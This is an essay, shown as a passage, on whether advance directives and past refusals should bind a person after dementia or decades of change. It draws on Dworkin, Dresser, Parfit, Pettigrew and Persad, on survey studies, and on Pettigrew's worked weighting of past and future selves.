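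This seems the most plausible account of a patient's interests, because it doesn't require treating either Margo's convictions or her happiness as worthless. Whether to give her antibiotics still depends on whether the healthy Margo would change her mind on seeing how happy she had become, and on how much authority the directive has apart from her interests, which Franklin-Hall does not try to settle.

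### Does Ines's refusal cover restoration?

At 30, Ines refused only enhancement. Taken literally, her refusal does not apply to an implant that restores memory she lost to disease. An AI that cited it to block the implant would be refusing on her behalf something she never refused. If clinicians can adjust the implant, they could aim to restore the memory she had before her illness and no more.

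Her reasons for refusing enhancement may also apply to treatment that her refusal did not mention. If she refused because she did not want an unfair advantage over her colleagues, that reason does not apply to recovering her memory at 85. But if she thought that a mind should not depend on a machine, her objection applies to memory recovery as well as enhancement. On Dworkin's account, though, a belief that she never turned into a decision about dementia has no authority as precedent autonomy and is only evidence about her best interests.

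That evidence could well favor the implant. Suppose Ines distrusted enhancement because she wanted to think for herself. Dementia is now destroying her ability to do so, and the implant might save it. The critical interest behind her refusal would then be a reason to treat her. Dworkin would let Margo die because of her convictions, and the same reasoning could easily favor restoring Ines.

There may also be a reason to restore people that does not depend on their convictions. Hershenov (2016), in *Death, Dignity, and Moral Status*, argues that Dworkin's two kinds of interest cannot explain why we should cure severe dementia. The patient may not consciously want a cure, and the disease has destroyed the parts of the brain her old convictions depended on. Hershenov concludes that everyone has an interest in healthy functioning, whether or not they care about it.

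Dworkin would say that the convictions remain hers, and most people's convictions surely favor a cure. But Hershenov's proposal does explain why restoration differs from enhancement, since it implies that Ines has an interest in a healthy memory but not in an extraordinary one. It does not follow that doctors may override a clear refusal, because a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion also has an interest in being healthy.

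### If she had refused the implant explicitly

If Ines had instead written at 70, "No brain implants, even to treat dementia," her refusal would cover this case, and the positions on Margo would lead to different conclusions about whether it binds her.

If Ines's dementia is severe, Dworkin's argument from autonomy supports her earlier refusal of the implant, however eager for it she seems now. If it is moderate, he would first have to decide whether she can still run her own life. He suggests that choices radically at odds with a patient's previous values may show that she cannot. This could become circular, because if wanting the implant proves that Ines has lost the capacity for autonomy, she can never change her mind about it once her dementia has begun. The evidence should come from the rest of her life, such as whether her other choices are stable and make sense together.

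Dresser's focus on the patient's future well-being could support either giving Ines the implant or withholding it. In favor of the implant, Ines wants it, and at 70 she could not know what living with dementia would be like. But the implant might restore the convictions behind her refusal, and she might then be horrified to find a device in her head. Dresser would have to count that horror in assessing her future well-being, whereas he can disregard Margo's earlier belief that dementia degrades her, because she will never hold it again. Even someone who thinks past wishes have no weight of their own would therefore have to consult Ines's record to estimate how she is likely to react.

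For Jaworska, a great deal depends on why Ines wants the implant. Ines is probably expressing a value if she keeps saying that she wants to know her grandchildren again and family has always mattered to her, but probably not if she agrees to whatever a friendly doctor describes. Her surrogate could explain the implant on several days and compare her answers. Jaworska's argument about survival does not apply to Ines, though, because she will live with or without the operation. She stands to lose less than Margo does, unless her dementia is making her miserable.

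Shiffrin's view also gives Ines's wish some weight, but gives equal weight to any resistance. If Ines agrees on Monday and pushes the surgeon away on Tuesday, both are exercises of her will. She may also be unable to imagine the effects of what she is choosing, so the choice gives her less control over her experience than choosing to go into the garden.

Franklin-Hall would ask whether Ines gave up her objection to implants or lost the ability to understand it. If she can no longer understand it, he would still count it, along with her present wish to recognize her family. He asks us to imagine a healthy Ines, who might keep her objection or might drop it after seeing how confused she has become. With a detailed record of her reasons, her surrogate could make a reasonable guess about which she would do.

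### Could doctors restore her only to ask?

Doctors could seemingly avoid this guessing by using the implant to restore Ines's ability to decide, then asking her whether she wants to keep it. They would switch it off if she said no.

That does not help if Ines has clearly refused the implant, for the same reason that doctors may not give an unconscious patient blood she has refused in order to ask her about it afterwards. Predicting that Ines would be grateful does not help either, because on Dworkin's account her refusal stands unless she withdrew it while capable.

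Even if nobody can tell whether her refusal covers the implant, the attempt could wrong her if she turned out to object, and how much would depend on her reasons. A month's trial would be a fairly small violation if she objected to depending on a machine for the rest of her life, but if she objected to having a device in her brain at all, the surgery would already have done what she wanted to avoid. A drug that restored her for an afternoon would be better than an implant for this purpose.

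It would also be hard to restore her capacity just to ask whether she wanted the implant. Once she could decide, nobody could switch it off against her will. To refuse it, she would have to agree to become demented again, fully understanding what that involved. A woman who would never have chosen the implant might keep it out of fear. Doctors would learn from her answer whether she was willing to give it up, but not whether she would have wanted it in the first place.

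Her answer might also depend on what the implant restored. Hershenov discusses two imaginary cures for dementia, one that restores people's old interests along with their abilities, and one that restores normal functioning but leaves their new preferences to chance. If the implant worked like the second, Ines could make decisions about her future, but her account of what she had meant at 30 would be unreliable.

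Suppose she still refuses, has the implant switched off, and asks for it again a month later. Doctors would have no reason to repeat the experiment, because her refusal would be recent, specific to this device, and made after living both with and without dementia. It would satisfy Dworkin's requirement of an actual decision about her present circumstances, and Dresser could hardly call it ill-informed.

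The refusal Ines actually made at 30 does not cover restoration, so doctors do not need to justify offering her the implant by saying that they are only asking. If her known reasons do not extend to restoration either, and she goes on wanting the implant over several weeks, they can offer it as treatment for her dementia. They should still ask her afterwards whether she wants to keep it.

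## Does the refusal still bind if the later self is like a different person?

Dworkin argues for following Margo's directive on the assumption that the woman who signed it and the woman with pneumonia are the same person. Dresser questioned this assumption in 1986. If dementia changed Margo so much that the original woman no longer exists, then the patient is someone else, and the original woman had no right to refuse antibiotics on a stranger's behalf.

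Ines's case could raise a similar doubt even if she never falls ill. She refused only cognitive enhancement, so she could accept treatments for aging and live to 230. By then she might remember almost nothing of being 30 and share few opinions with the woman who refused.

### When does one person become another?

Dresser's argument depends on the claim that one individual has ceased to exist and another has taken her place. When people say that someone became a different person after a divorce or a war, they usually mean something weaker, that her character changed. Dresser's stricter claim comes from the psychological continuity account of identity, on which a person lasts only as long as her memories, intentions, beliefs and character continue in the right way. According to the argument, a directive has authority only over its author, and severe dementia destroys the psychological links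 between the author and the patient, so the patient is somebody else and the directive has no authority over her.

The answer depends largely on what counts as remaining the same person. The philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished direct psychological connections, such as remembering a particular conversation or still holding a particular belief, from continuity, which requires only overlapping chains of such connections. A woman of 85 may remember nothing that happened when she was five, but she remembers being 70, at 70 she remembered being 50, and so on in an unbroken chain back to childhood.

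Dementia does not clearly turn a patient into a different person. Alzheimer's disease usually develops over years, and a patient's psychology stays mostly the same from one week to the next. If an unbroken chain of psychological connections is enough for identity, she may remain the same person until the disease is so severe that hardly anything carries over from one day to the next. Dresser's argument would apply sooner if identity required many direct connections between the patient and the person who wrote the directive, but then most healthy adults would not be the same people as the small children they grew from.

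The conclusion also has consequences that hardly anyone accepts. If dementia ended Margo's existence, her heirs could claim her house while she was still painting in it. The legal scholar Govind Persad defends directives even if dementia produces a new individual, but does not think it usually does. In *Advance directives, personal identity, and the body* (2019), Persad accepts that someone with dementia may overrule her own directive if she still has enough capacity. Toomey would give identity a larger role. *As Long As I'm Me* (2021) argues that bioethicists should ask whether someone with dementia is still the same person, rather than whether she has decision-making capacity.

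The philosopher David DeGrazia disputes a different step, the inference that a patient who has lost the capacities of a person is no longer the same individual. He points out that this assumes we are essentially persons, meaning that we could not exist without being persons. Perhaps we are essentially something simpler, such as conscious minds. Margo could then stop being a person and still exist, much as a dancer who loses the use of her legs stops being a dancer and still exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, however, that even if losing personhood does not automatically end someone's existence, anyone who accepts the psychological account may still think that such a drastic change does.

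### Can someone control her successor?

In *Deciding for Others* (1990), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argue that if the change does produce a new individual, the directive's authority depends on whether that individual is a person. If she is, letting someone else run her affairs would violate her rights as a person. If she isn't, she lacks those rights, and the earlier person has "something like a property right" to decide what happens to her. The encyclopedia compares this to people's control over what happens to their own corpses.

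But a corpse cannot enjoy painting or feel pain, and the encyclopedia calls it controversial to extend such a right to a conscious being. Even if the right exists, it presumably has limits. A dog's owner may decide whether the dog has an expensive operation but may not leave it in agony. By the same reasoning, a woman might be entitled to refuse a memory implant for her successor but not pain relief.

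Two years earlier, Buchanan argued in *Advance directives and the personal identity problem* that the conflict is never between two persons. In his view, permanent unconsciousness and dementia destroy some of the preconditions for being a person at all, so doctors need not choose between the former person's wishes and a new person's life. This is plausible for permanent unconsciousness and perhaps for the last stage of Alzheimer's disease, but much less so for a patient who still cares about her family. Jaworska would count such a patient as a person with authority of her own.

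*Authority Without Identity* (Persad, 2019) bases the directive's authority on rights over the body. Persad starts from Judith Jarvis Thomson's thought experiment about a famous violinist who can survive only by using another person's body. Thomson argued that the violinist's right to life does not include a right to that body, so its owner may disconnect him. Persad argues that a woman who lives in a body before developing dementia acquires rights over it that outlast her, and that these can sometimes override her successor's claims. At their strongest, these rights might justify withdrawing artificial life support. They might also limit what the successor does with the body, which would matter to people who care strongly about religious diets or about who their sexual partners are.

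A reply, *Some notes on the nature and limits of posthumous rights* (2020), suggests that our rights over our bodies may fundamentally be rights over our selves. If so, they would end when the self does, even if the body survives. Persad's argument suits Ines's refusal better than many other wishes, because "no device in my head" is about her body. But Persad gives the earlier wishes most weight when they do not conflict with the successor's crucial interests, and recovering her memory could be one of those interests.

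### Caring less about a distant self

The philosopher Jeff McMahan reaches a similar problem without supposing that a new individual has appeared. We each have a special concern for ourselves, which philosophers call prudential concern. It is why a person dreads her own surgery in a way she does not dread a stranger's. McMahan thinks this concern should be proportionate to the psychological connection between a person's present and future selves, even though both belong to one individual. Most people assume instead that it depends only on identity, so that a woman has as much reason to care about herself at 90 as about herself next week.

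On this view, Margo had little prudential reason to care about the contented woman she would become, and that woman has little stake in the earlier Margo's convictions. This is a problem for Dworkin, who thought Margo's old convictions remained her most important interests because she was still the same individual. If McMahan is right, those interests can weaken even though she is the same individual.

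McMahan nevertheless sides with the earlier Margo. He calls her the "higher self" because she was rational and autonomous, and he points out that her interests belong to the longer and more unified part of the life. He also doubts that a severely demented patient has a strong interest in living longer. Jaworska thinks this last claim is controversial and that the outcome should depend on how much is at stake for each self. If a woman had refused treatment only to avoid complicating her relations with relatives she did not much like, that would be a weak reason to let her die once she is enjoying her days.

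*Personal Identity and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* draws what may seem the more natural conclusion from McMahan's premises, that a directive loses authority as the connection between the earlier and later selves weakens. But a person can have the authority to make a decision without caring much about whom it affects. A man may leave his money to a nephew he has never met, and his will is just as valid if he cares little about the nephew. So McMahan's view shows that an old refusal may do little for the later self's own good, but it would take a further argument to show that the earlier self had no right to make it.

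DeGrazia suggests that a person has more reason to care about her future self if she sees that self as a true stage in her life story. The encyclopedia's objection is that this makes prudential concern a matter of choice, when rationality is supposed to require it. Including a stranger in your life story would not give you prudential reasons to look after him. If the objection is right, Ines cannot tie her later self to her refusal merely by declaring at 30 that the woman of 230 will still be her in every way that matters.

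### Is dementia a transformation?

Mrs Black, a real patient, learned at 85 that she had mid-stage dementia. She could not recall her relatives' names or faces, but her nurses thought she was exceptionally happy. When she developed a dangerous infection, her caregivers wanted to treat it. Her son pointed out that she had an advance directive refusing life-prolonging treatment if she ever became unable to recognize her family, and the directive was followed. Walsh (2020) disagrees with that decision in *Cognitive Transformation, Dementia, and the Moral Weight of Advance Directives*, and argues that the preferences people develop during dementia are legitimate and deserve weight.

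Walsh's argument uses the philosopher L. A. Paul's idea of a transformative experience. A person can learn what such an experience is like for her only by having it, and it changes some of the things she cares about most. Paul's examples include having a first child, fighting in a war and getting a cochlear implant. Walsh thinks dementia is transformative too. Mrs Black could not have known what her life with dementia would be like, and living it changed what she wanted.

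Paul agrees in *Whose Preferences?* (2020), which treats a person as a series of selves. It argues that Mrs Black had no higher preference, held both before and after her illness, that could settle the conflict between what she wanted then and what she wants now. Families therefore should not expect a directive to reveal what their relative "really" wants, or blame themselves when they cannot reconcile her past and present wishes. This argument undermines confidence in the directive, but if neither self speaks for the whole person, it gives no reason to favor the present wish either.

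Persad (2020), in *Advance Directives and Transformative Experience*, replies to Walsh that we can give some weight to the patient's present preferences and still give more to her directive. Walsh had also argued that doctors are in practice reluctant to follow directives that harm contented patients. Persad answers that doctors do many things they shouldn't, such as failing to discuss costs with patients, so their behavior is poor evidence about ethics. Mrs Black's dementia was also not severe, so she could presumably still make understandable requests, whereas Dworkin's view was about people who had declined much further.

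The more important disagreement is about what someone should do before a transformation she cannot imagine. According to Persad, Paul's own framework does not tell people to undergo transformations and see what they come to want. Someone who does not value that kind of discovery has good reason to avoid the transformation. A person can also welcome one transformation and reject another, just as many people want children but do not want to emigrate. We are also not completely ignorant about dementia, since some forms are reversible and people who have recovered could describe it.

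These points apply to enhancement at least as well as to dementia. Nobody chooses dementia, and the only way to avoid it may be to die sooner, but Ines can refuse a memory implant and go on living. By the time she is 60, thousands of people may have had one for years, and some may have had it removed. Their reports would not tell her exactly what it would be like for her, but she would know far more than Mrs Black did when she wrote her directive. If the change still looks unappealing, Ines can reasonably refuse it. That supports her right to refuse at 30, but it does not show that the refusal should still bind her if she changes her mind.

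Persad also warns that people may take drastic steps if they cannot rely on directives. Someone who fears dementia might choose assisted suicide earlier than she otherwise would, while she can still arrange it. Similarly, if Ines believed that her AI would drop her refusal as soon as she became confused, she might give away the money that would pay for an implant, or cut off relatives who favored one. Even people who find Walsh's argument convincing therefore have a practical reason to give refusals some protection after a person loses capacity.

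The ethicist Karin Jongsma gives another reason to discount the later wish. She argues that changes in values during dementia do not count because the disease causes them and the patient never chose them. *The problem of value change* (2024) rejects this, arguing that how a value changed is irrelevant so long as the person can still hold values. The dispute matters for patients like Mrs Black, but much less for a healthy woman who changes her mind about enhancement over several decades. Disease did not cause her new view, so even Jongsma's distinction would favor her later self.

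### Two hundred years of ordinary living

At 230, Ines has a clear mind and asks for the enhancement that she refused at 30. Her chain of continuity is unbroken, because each year she remembers and resembles the person she was the year before. But her direct connections to her 30-year-old self can fade. As an illustration, if 2% of the remaining connections disappeared each year, about 36% would be left after 50 years (0.98^50) and about 2% after 200. The real loss would probably slow down, since some memories and traits last a lifetime, and nobody knows how to count these connections. Still, if direct connections matter, a very long life might make healthy people as different from their earlier selves as dementia was supposed to have made Margo.

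Ines's refusal does not bind her at 230, whether or not she is still the same person, so nobody has to settle that question first. If she is the same person, she can withdraw her own refusal, as any capable adult can. If she is a new person, the case against binding her is even clearer on Buchanan and Brock's reasoning. They allow the earlier self to control a successor only if the successor is not a person, and Ines certainly is one. She has all the rights of a person, and a woman who lived two centuries ago cannot make her decisions for her.

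McMahan's argument also supports giving Ines's later views more weight than her early refusal. He favored the earlier Margo partly because her interests belonged to the longer, more unified part of her life. Ines had been an adult for only about a dozen years when she refused, and she has lived two hundred since. If she now developed dementia, the woman she had been for most of those two centuries would have the best claim to speak for her whole life. A surrogate should then care much more about what she thought at 150 or 220 than about what she thought at 30, unless she had kept the same view throughout.

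Only Persad's argument could help the earlier self here. If long life produced a new person, the woman of 30 would be the body's earlier occupant, and Persad treats that occupant's claims as morally prior. But it would be very strange to let someone who occupied the body for a few decades restrict a healthy person who had occupied it for more than a century. Persad is writing about dementia and does not defend this result, but the case suggests that occupying the body first cannot be the only thing that matters.

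If Ines claims to be a different person from the woman who made the refusal, it is also unclear why she should own that woman's savings. Pettigrew (2023) takes a more moderate view in *Dementia, decision-making, and changing selves*. He treats a person as a collective of selves who take turns making decisions, much as members of a university department take turns as its head. No single self is the "real" person. The current self may favor her own projects somewhat, but she owes something to the others, particularly if they made sacrifices that benefit her.

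Pettigrew's example is an estate that a person's earlier selves worked to build and wanted to leave to their family. He is more doubtful about a lifelong vegetarian who wants meat late in life. Her earlier selves gave up some pleasure, but this does not obviously oblige her to give up more. Ines's refusal seems closer to the vegetarian's case. She may have lost promotions to enhanced colleagues for the sake of an unaltered mind, and it would be sad to see that effort abandoned, but the woman of 230 received nothing in exchange for a promise to continue it.

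Even in severe dementia, Pettigrew would rarely override the later self's values. He thinks the disease makes people's beliefs about consequences less reliable but doesn't make what they care about less legitimate. If Ines at 85 wants the implant because she longs to recognize her grandchildren, others should respect that longing and check whether the implant would let her recognize them.

### What do other people think?

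Philosophers' arguments about identity often end by appealing to what seems right in a particular case, so several researchers have asked the public about such cases. Earp, Latham and Tobia (2020), in *Personal Transformation and Advance Directives*, found weaker support for following an earlier directive when the patient had changed for the better.

Later experiments measured whether people thought a patient was still her "true self", a psychological term for who someone really is. A man who behaves cruelly after a brain injury is still the same individual in the strict sense, but his wife may feel that he is not really himself. In a 2023 study by Earp and other colleagues, participants read about a patient with dementia who lacked capacity and now wanted something different from what she had asked for in advance. The overwhelming majority of those who thought she was still her true self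 set aside her earlier instructions.

Participants in that study decided only for somebody else. Toomey, Lewis and colleagues, in *Advance Medical Decision-Making Differs Across First- and Third-Person Perspectives*, first asked 1,445 Americans aged about 18 to 50 to imagine a future in which they, their best friend or a stranger called Robin had lost substantial mental abilities and then developed a fatal but treatable illness. Those thinking of themselves or a friend chose whether they would want treatment, while the researchers assigned Robin's preference at random.

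The participants then watched a 30-second time-lapse film of nature, to suggest the passing of years. In the second part of the story, the person was in their 70s and had Alzheimer's disease. They had lost many memories, generally did not recognize their family, and now wanted the opposite of what they had wanted before. Participants rated on a six-point scale whether doctors should treat the patient. They also judged whether the patient, though in a superficial sense the same person, was still their true self, deep down inside.

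Overall, 72% of people followed the later wish when the patient now wanted treatment, and 60% followed it when the patient now refused treatment. They were less willing to follow it when they themselves were the patient.

| | Own future self | Best friend | Stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed a later wish for treatment | 59% | 77% | 78% |
| Followed a later wish against treatment | 54% | 63% | 64% |
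| Saw the patient who now wanted treatment as still their true self | 51% | 70% | 75% |
| Saw the patient who now refused treatment as still their true self | 53% | 62% | 59% |

Forty-one percent of people would hold their own future self to an earlier refusal, compared with 23% for a friend and 22% for a stranger. The researchers had expected this difference only when the patient expressed the new wish emphatically, but it also appeared when the wording was mild.

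Judgments about the true self may explain part of the pattern. When the patient now wanted treatment, people who saw the true self in her were more likely to give it, whether or not she was a stranger. When she now refused treatment, this link held only for strangers. Toomey and colleagues also measured these judgments without manipulating them, so the treatment decision could have influenced the judgment. Someone who has just decided to treat Robin may prefer to think that Robin's true self is still there.

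### What can such experiments show?

Majority opinion cannot settle who is right about Margo, but *Experimental philosophical bioethics and normative inference* (Earp, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) describes several more modest ways to use people's judgments in an ethical argument. One is to give some moral weight to a judgment that people make consistently. Other considerations can outweigh that judgment, but philosophers who reject it have to explain why. By this standard, the public's willingness to follow a patient's later wish is only a mild difficulty for Dworkin, because people were close to evenly divided about their own future selves.

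Experiments can also expose judgments that we should distrust. In one study, participants watched the same video of a child having blood taken, and those who believed the child was called Samuel rated the pain as greater than those who believed the name was Samantha. A child's name does not affect how much a finger-prick hurts, so at least some of the ratings were unreliable. The same argument may apply to judgments about dementia. If a patient's right to have her later wish followed depends only on facts about her, it should not matter whether the participant imagines herself or Robin as the patient. Some of the answers must then be wrong, but we cannot tell from the experiment whether people defer too much to others or too little to their own future selves.

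Perhaps neither group is wrong. When someone holds her future self to a refusal, she exercises an authority over her own life that she does not have over Robin's. She may think it reasonable for Robin to make the same choice but still be reluctant to make it for Robin.

In the stories, the patient who wanted treatment was generally happy and the patient who refused it was generally depressed. This made the stories believable, but it also means that someone who treated a happy Robin may have been respecting Robin's wish or may have thought that a happy person should live. The second reason would support Dresser's concern with present well-being and would tell us little about whose decision has authority.

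Nobody in the experiment had really changed their mind, either. The participants' median age was 34, and those who imagined themselves with Alzheimer's had stated their own preference minutes before. They were in the position of Ines when she makes her refusal, so the experiment did not measure what people think at 75, after living through the years in between. The earlier wishes were also unwritten, and every decision was about treatment for a fatal illness. Toomey and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to decisions with less certain consequences.

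None of these studies asked about a healthy person who refused an enhancement and wanted it decades later. The finding about changes for the better suggests that participants' own views of enhancement could complicate such a study. Previous research found that people tend to read their own values into other people's true selves, so someone who admires enhancement may see the Ines who asks for it as the real one, and someone who dislikes it may favor the Ines who refused.

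### What does this mean for surrogates?

The experiments suggest that surrogates who try to choose as the patient would have chosen are likely to underestimate how often she would have wanted her earlier decision to stand. A daughter who sees her mother smiling in the garden may feel sure that her mother would want the antibiotics, yet the daughter might well say that she would want doctors to follow her own directive.

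Knowing the patient well may not correct this. In the experiment, people treated their best friends almost exactly as they treated strangers. Toomey and colleagues suspect that this is mainly because people have special access to their own reasons, and that how much they know about someone else matters less. If so, Ines's AI could have fifty years of her conversations and still judge her without that access, as a friend would. A model that has learned from what people say about other patients might also reproduce their readiness to set old refusals aside, although nobody has tested this.

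The mistake would be about what Ines wanted. That would not mean her surrogate should always do what she wanted at 30. She may have been wrong about what life with dementia would be like, and the people who can see her at 85 know something she did not. A surrogate who follows her present wish for that reason should admit to overriding the earlier one, and should not claim that she would have made the same decision.

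Ines can prevent much of this confusion while she still has capacity. Her AI could describe a future in which she is confused but cheerful and keeps asking for the implant, then ask whether she would want others to follow her refusal or her later requests, and why. It should ask about her own future because she might answer quite differently about a friend's. If she says her surrogate may use their own judgment, they can give her happiness at that point as much weight as they think it deserves. If she says the refusal should stand however happy she seems, they will at least know that she had considered this situation.

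## Do past wishes count against a person who can still decide?

At 60, Ines has capacity and wants the enhancement she refused at 30. She has the authority to decide, so nobody may use her old refusal to stop her. But she could still decide badly, just as a man can make a mistake by spending all his own savings on a boat he can't sail. Her old refusal could matter to whether the enhancement is prudent, meaning good for her considering her whole life. If she cared for decades about keeping her mind unaltered, altering it now might make her life go worse.

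### Can a desire matter after it has gone?

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) examines the theory that a prudent person does whatever will best fulfil her desires over her whole life. People who hold this theory usually think that timing does not matter, so a desire she will have in twenty years counts as much as an equally strong desire she has today. Parfit asks whether the desires she used to have should count too.

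Some past wishes obviously should not count. A man who wants to swim when the moon rises this evening may want this only if he still feels like it then. Parfit calls such a desire conditional on its own persistence. Other desires do not have this condition. In Parfit's example, a stranger on a train tells him about her life's ambitions, and by the end of the journey he strongly wants her to succeed. He knows the feeling will not last, but he wants her to succeed whether or not he still cares.

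Ines's refusal resembles the wish for the stranger. At 30 she asked her AI to hold her to it, which would make no sense if she had wanted to avoid enhancement only while she felt that way. So she can't dismiss the refusal as easily as the man can dismiss his plan to swim.

Her reason for no longer wanting to refuse also matters. Parfit thinks people can usually ignore a desire they lost because they changed their minds about what is worth wanting, since it depended on a judgment they now reject. Ines believes she was wrong at 30, so she seems free to ignore her refusal. Parfit makes an exception for people who think they have become less wise. If Ines thought that years among enhanced colleagues had weakened a conviction that was right all along, she should give the old conviction more weight. But then she would still believe what she believed at 30, even if she cared about it less, so she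 would be following her present judgment.

People can also lose a desire without deciding that its object is less valuable. Between the ages of 7 and 24, Parfit wanted above all to be a poet, and he wanted to be one even if he later preferred another career. He lost the desire but never decided that poetry was less worthwhile. If past desires count as much as present ones, he has a strong reason to write poems now, even though he no longer wants to. Parfit says most of us would find that hard to believe. Ines would be in the same position if she still admired unaltered minds but had become more interested in finishing her research.

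### Why not ignore past desires altogether?

Most people would call Ines imprudent if she spent her whole pension at 60 and ignored what she will want at 90. But if she may ignore what she wanted at 30 because she does not want it now, perhaps she may also ignore what she will want at 90 if she does not want that now. Parfit uses this difficulty to attack the theory of prudence, not to recommend that people obey their old desires. Still, anyone who thinks prudence requires concern for the future has to explain why the past is different.

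One possible explanation is that Ines would get no satisfaction from fulfilling a desire she no longer has. That is a good reason to forget about the swim, but some desires are not about satisfaction. Parfit imagines spending fifty years trying to save Venice, which a flood destroys after his death. He would never know, but he thinks we could defend the claim that his life went less well because its main work was in vain. Similarly, Ines might think that giving up at 60 would partly waste her decades of effort to keep her mind unaltered.

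The dead, however, never changed their minds. Parfit also imagines losing interest in Venice while he is alive and wondering whether to keep paying into a fund to preserve it. It would be strange to call him irrational for stopping, even if saving the city had been his strongest desire for fifty years. In *Past Desires and the Dead*, Luper argues that Parfit can deny that we have reason to fulfil desires we no longer care about without being indifferent to what happens after our deaths. But Luper has doubts about Parfit's case for that denial.

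Ines might consult her earlier self out of modesty, since she was as sure of her views at 30 as she is now. Parfit points out that if she should not assume her present views are the best ones, she should not assume her own views are better than other people's either. She would then have to give equal weight to everyone she thinks as likely to be right as she is, and that group would include millions of people besides her 30-year-old self.

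A LessWrong *Book review* of the philosopher Meghan Sullivan's *Time Biases* suggests the more practical question of whether a woman who refused enhancement at 30 has since learned anything that would have changed her decision. News that surgery had become safer might have persuaded her then if she refused because of the risk, but not if she refused on principle.

### Does she owe her earlier self anything?

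The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it strange for someone to base what he does for himself partly on what he wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, replies with the invented case of Blandine, who for years wanted to be a musician. She gave up time with friends to practice and to study, so that she could support herself while she played. Recently she lost interest in music and became fascinated by particle physics, and her studying has earned her a university place. Pettigrew thinks she should give some weight to the wishes of the past selves whose sacrifices got her there, much as a woman might consider the hopes of a dead grandmother who gave up her own interests to educate her.

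But the grandmother never abandoned her hopes, whereas Blandine did. Pettigrew answers that if we think of a person as a series of selves, the earlier Blandine did not change her mind either, because a different self replaced her. This will persuade only people who accept that picture. If Ines at 60 is the same woman who made the refusal, it is hard to see why she can't release herself from it.

Even on Pettigrew's view, Ines probably owes her earlier self little. He thinks an obligation arises only if the present self has benefited from a sacrifice, and an act is not a sacrifice if the person expected something in return. Suppose Ines learned four languages by hard study because she would not take a memory drug, and she still benefits at 60 because she enjoys them. If she did the work so that she could remain unenhanced for life, she expected something in return. By Pettigrew's test, her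 work was then not a sacrifice, and she owes her earlier self nothing for it, even if that expectation is disappointed.

Deathbed conversions seem to provide another argument for counting past wishes. Bill, a lifelong atheist who was proud of facing death without religion, is terrified at the end and wants a priest. Many people feel that he shouldn't call one, which suggests that his old values still count. Pettigrew thinks Bill's values have not changed and that fear is stopping him from acting on them. He also imagines a woman who sincerely converts after seeing Michelangelo's *Pietà* and is then fatally injured in a car accident. He finds it much easier to accept that she may call a priest. Ines at 60 is more like this woman than like Bill, since she has been thinking calmly for a year.

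### How Pettigrew combines the selves

Pettigrew proposes that a person making a decision should average the values of her past, present and future selves, giving some more weight than others. For factual questions, such as the risk that surgery will go wrong, she should rely on her present beliefs, because they should already reflect what she has learned.

Decision theorists use a number called a utility to represent how strongly someone values an outcome. To evaluate an option, Ines multiplies each self's utility by that self's weight and adds the results. The weights must sum to 1. Suppose having the enhancement at 60 is worth −8 to Ines at 30, +3 at 60 and +6 at 90, and going without it is worth 0 to all three. With equal weights, the enhancement scores (−8 + 3 + 6) / 3, or about +0.3, which is slightly better than going without. If the 30-year-old gets half the weight and the others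 a quarter each, the enhancement scores (0.5 × −8) + (0.25 × 3) + (0.25 × 6) = −1.75, and Ines should go without.

| Weighting | Ines at 30 | Ines at 60 | Ines at 90 | Score for the enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | +0.3 |
| Most weight at 30 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −1.75 |
| Most weight at 60 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | +1.0 |
| No weight at 30 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +4.5 |

If the two older selves share the remaining weight equally, the score falls below zero once the 30-year-old has more than 36% of the weight. Equal weighting gives her 33%, so a small increase would reverse the advice.

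Pettigrew suggests that people give more weight to selves with whom they share more memories and values, which usually favors the self who is deciding. Ines might therefore use the second row of the table at 30 and the third at 60, and get opposite answers. She could pay at 30 to rule out the enhancement, then pay again at 60 to undo that, and end up poorer than if she had done nothing. Some theorists think anyone open to this kind of loss is irrational. Pettigrew disagrees, because there is no fixed set of values by which to judge both decisions. Giving all her selves equal weight throughout life would prevent the reversal, but Pettigrew thinks it could alienate Ines from her decisions, because selves she barely recognizes would have as much influence as her present self.

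The example also assumes that going without the enhancement would be worth 0 to Ines at 90. Pettigrew's method evaluates each possible life using the values of the selves who would live it. If an unenhanced Ines would be proud of her unaltered mind at 90, and valued going without the enhancement at +4, that option would score about +1.3 with equal weights, which is higher than the enhancement's score.

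The +6 needs similar care, because the enhancement itself may cause Ines to approve of being enhanced. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, imagines a government that steers a reluctant man into adopting a child. He will be glad afterwards because he will love the child, but Pettigrew does not think this makes the steering legitimate. A choice can also make someone prefer the alternative. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, describes someone who would prefer being single if he married and being married if he stayed single. If enhancement affected Ines like this, she would regret either choice, and her preferences would give her no stable way to decide which life was better.

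Parfit's argument also counts against averaging when a refusal rests on a moral belief. He discusses Thomas Nagel's example of a young man who values risk and spontaneity but expects to value security and status in twenty years. If the young man thinks those future values are worthless, Parfit says it would be irrational for him to give them the same weight as his present values. Likewise, if Ines refused at 30 because she thought enhancement was unfair, and now thinks she was mistaken, the −8 comes from a reason she now rejects. Pettigrew avoids this objection by assuming that no set of values is objectively correct, which many people with strong convictions about enhancement would deny.

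### Are the numbers on the same scale?

We can measure one self's utilities by finding out which gambles she would accept. If Ines is indifferent between an outcome and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best thing she can imagine and a 30% chance of the worst, the outcome lies 70% of the way up her scale. But the numbers at the top and bottom of the scale are arbitrary. Pettigrew compares averaging utilities from different scales to averaging temperatures when some are in Celsius and others in Fahrenheit.

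A mistake about scale can matter as much as the choice of weights. If one unit for Ines at 30 is worth only half a unit for her older selves, her −8 becomes −4 on their scale. The same weights then give +0.25 instead of −1.75, which changes the advice.

One way to compare the values of different selves is to set each self's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. Pettigrew objects that a man could then raise the value of his ice cream just by imagining a new and more horrible torture. Ines could instead try to judge whether being enhanced would be worse for her at 30 than missing the enhancement would be at 60, but she would have to imagine the feelings of someone she may hardly remember. Pettigrew prefers to match intervals, using differences in value that are equally large for two selves to line up their scales. If a month of severe back pain would be just as bad for Ines at both ages, it could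 serve as a common unit. Her AI's records might help by showing what she gave up to avoid enhancement when she was young, though a lost promotion may have meant more to her then than it would now.

### Who chooses the weights?

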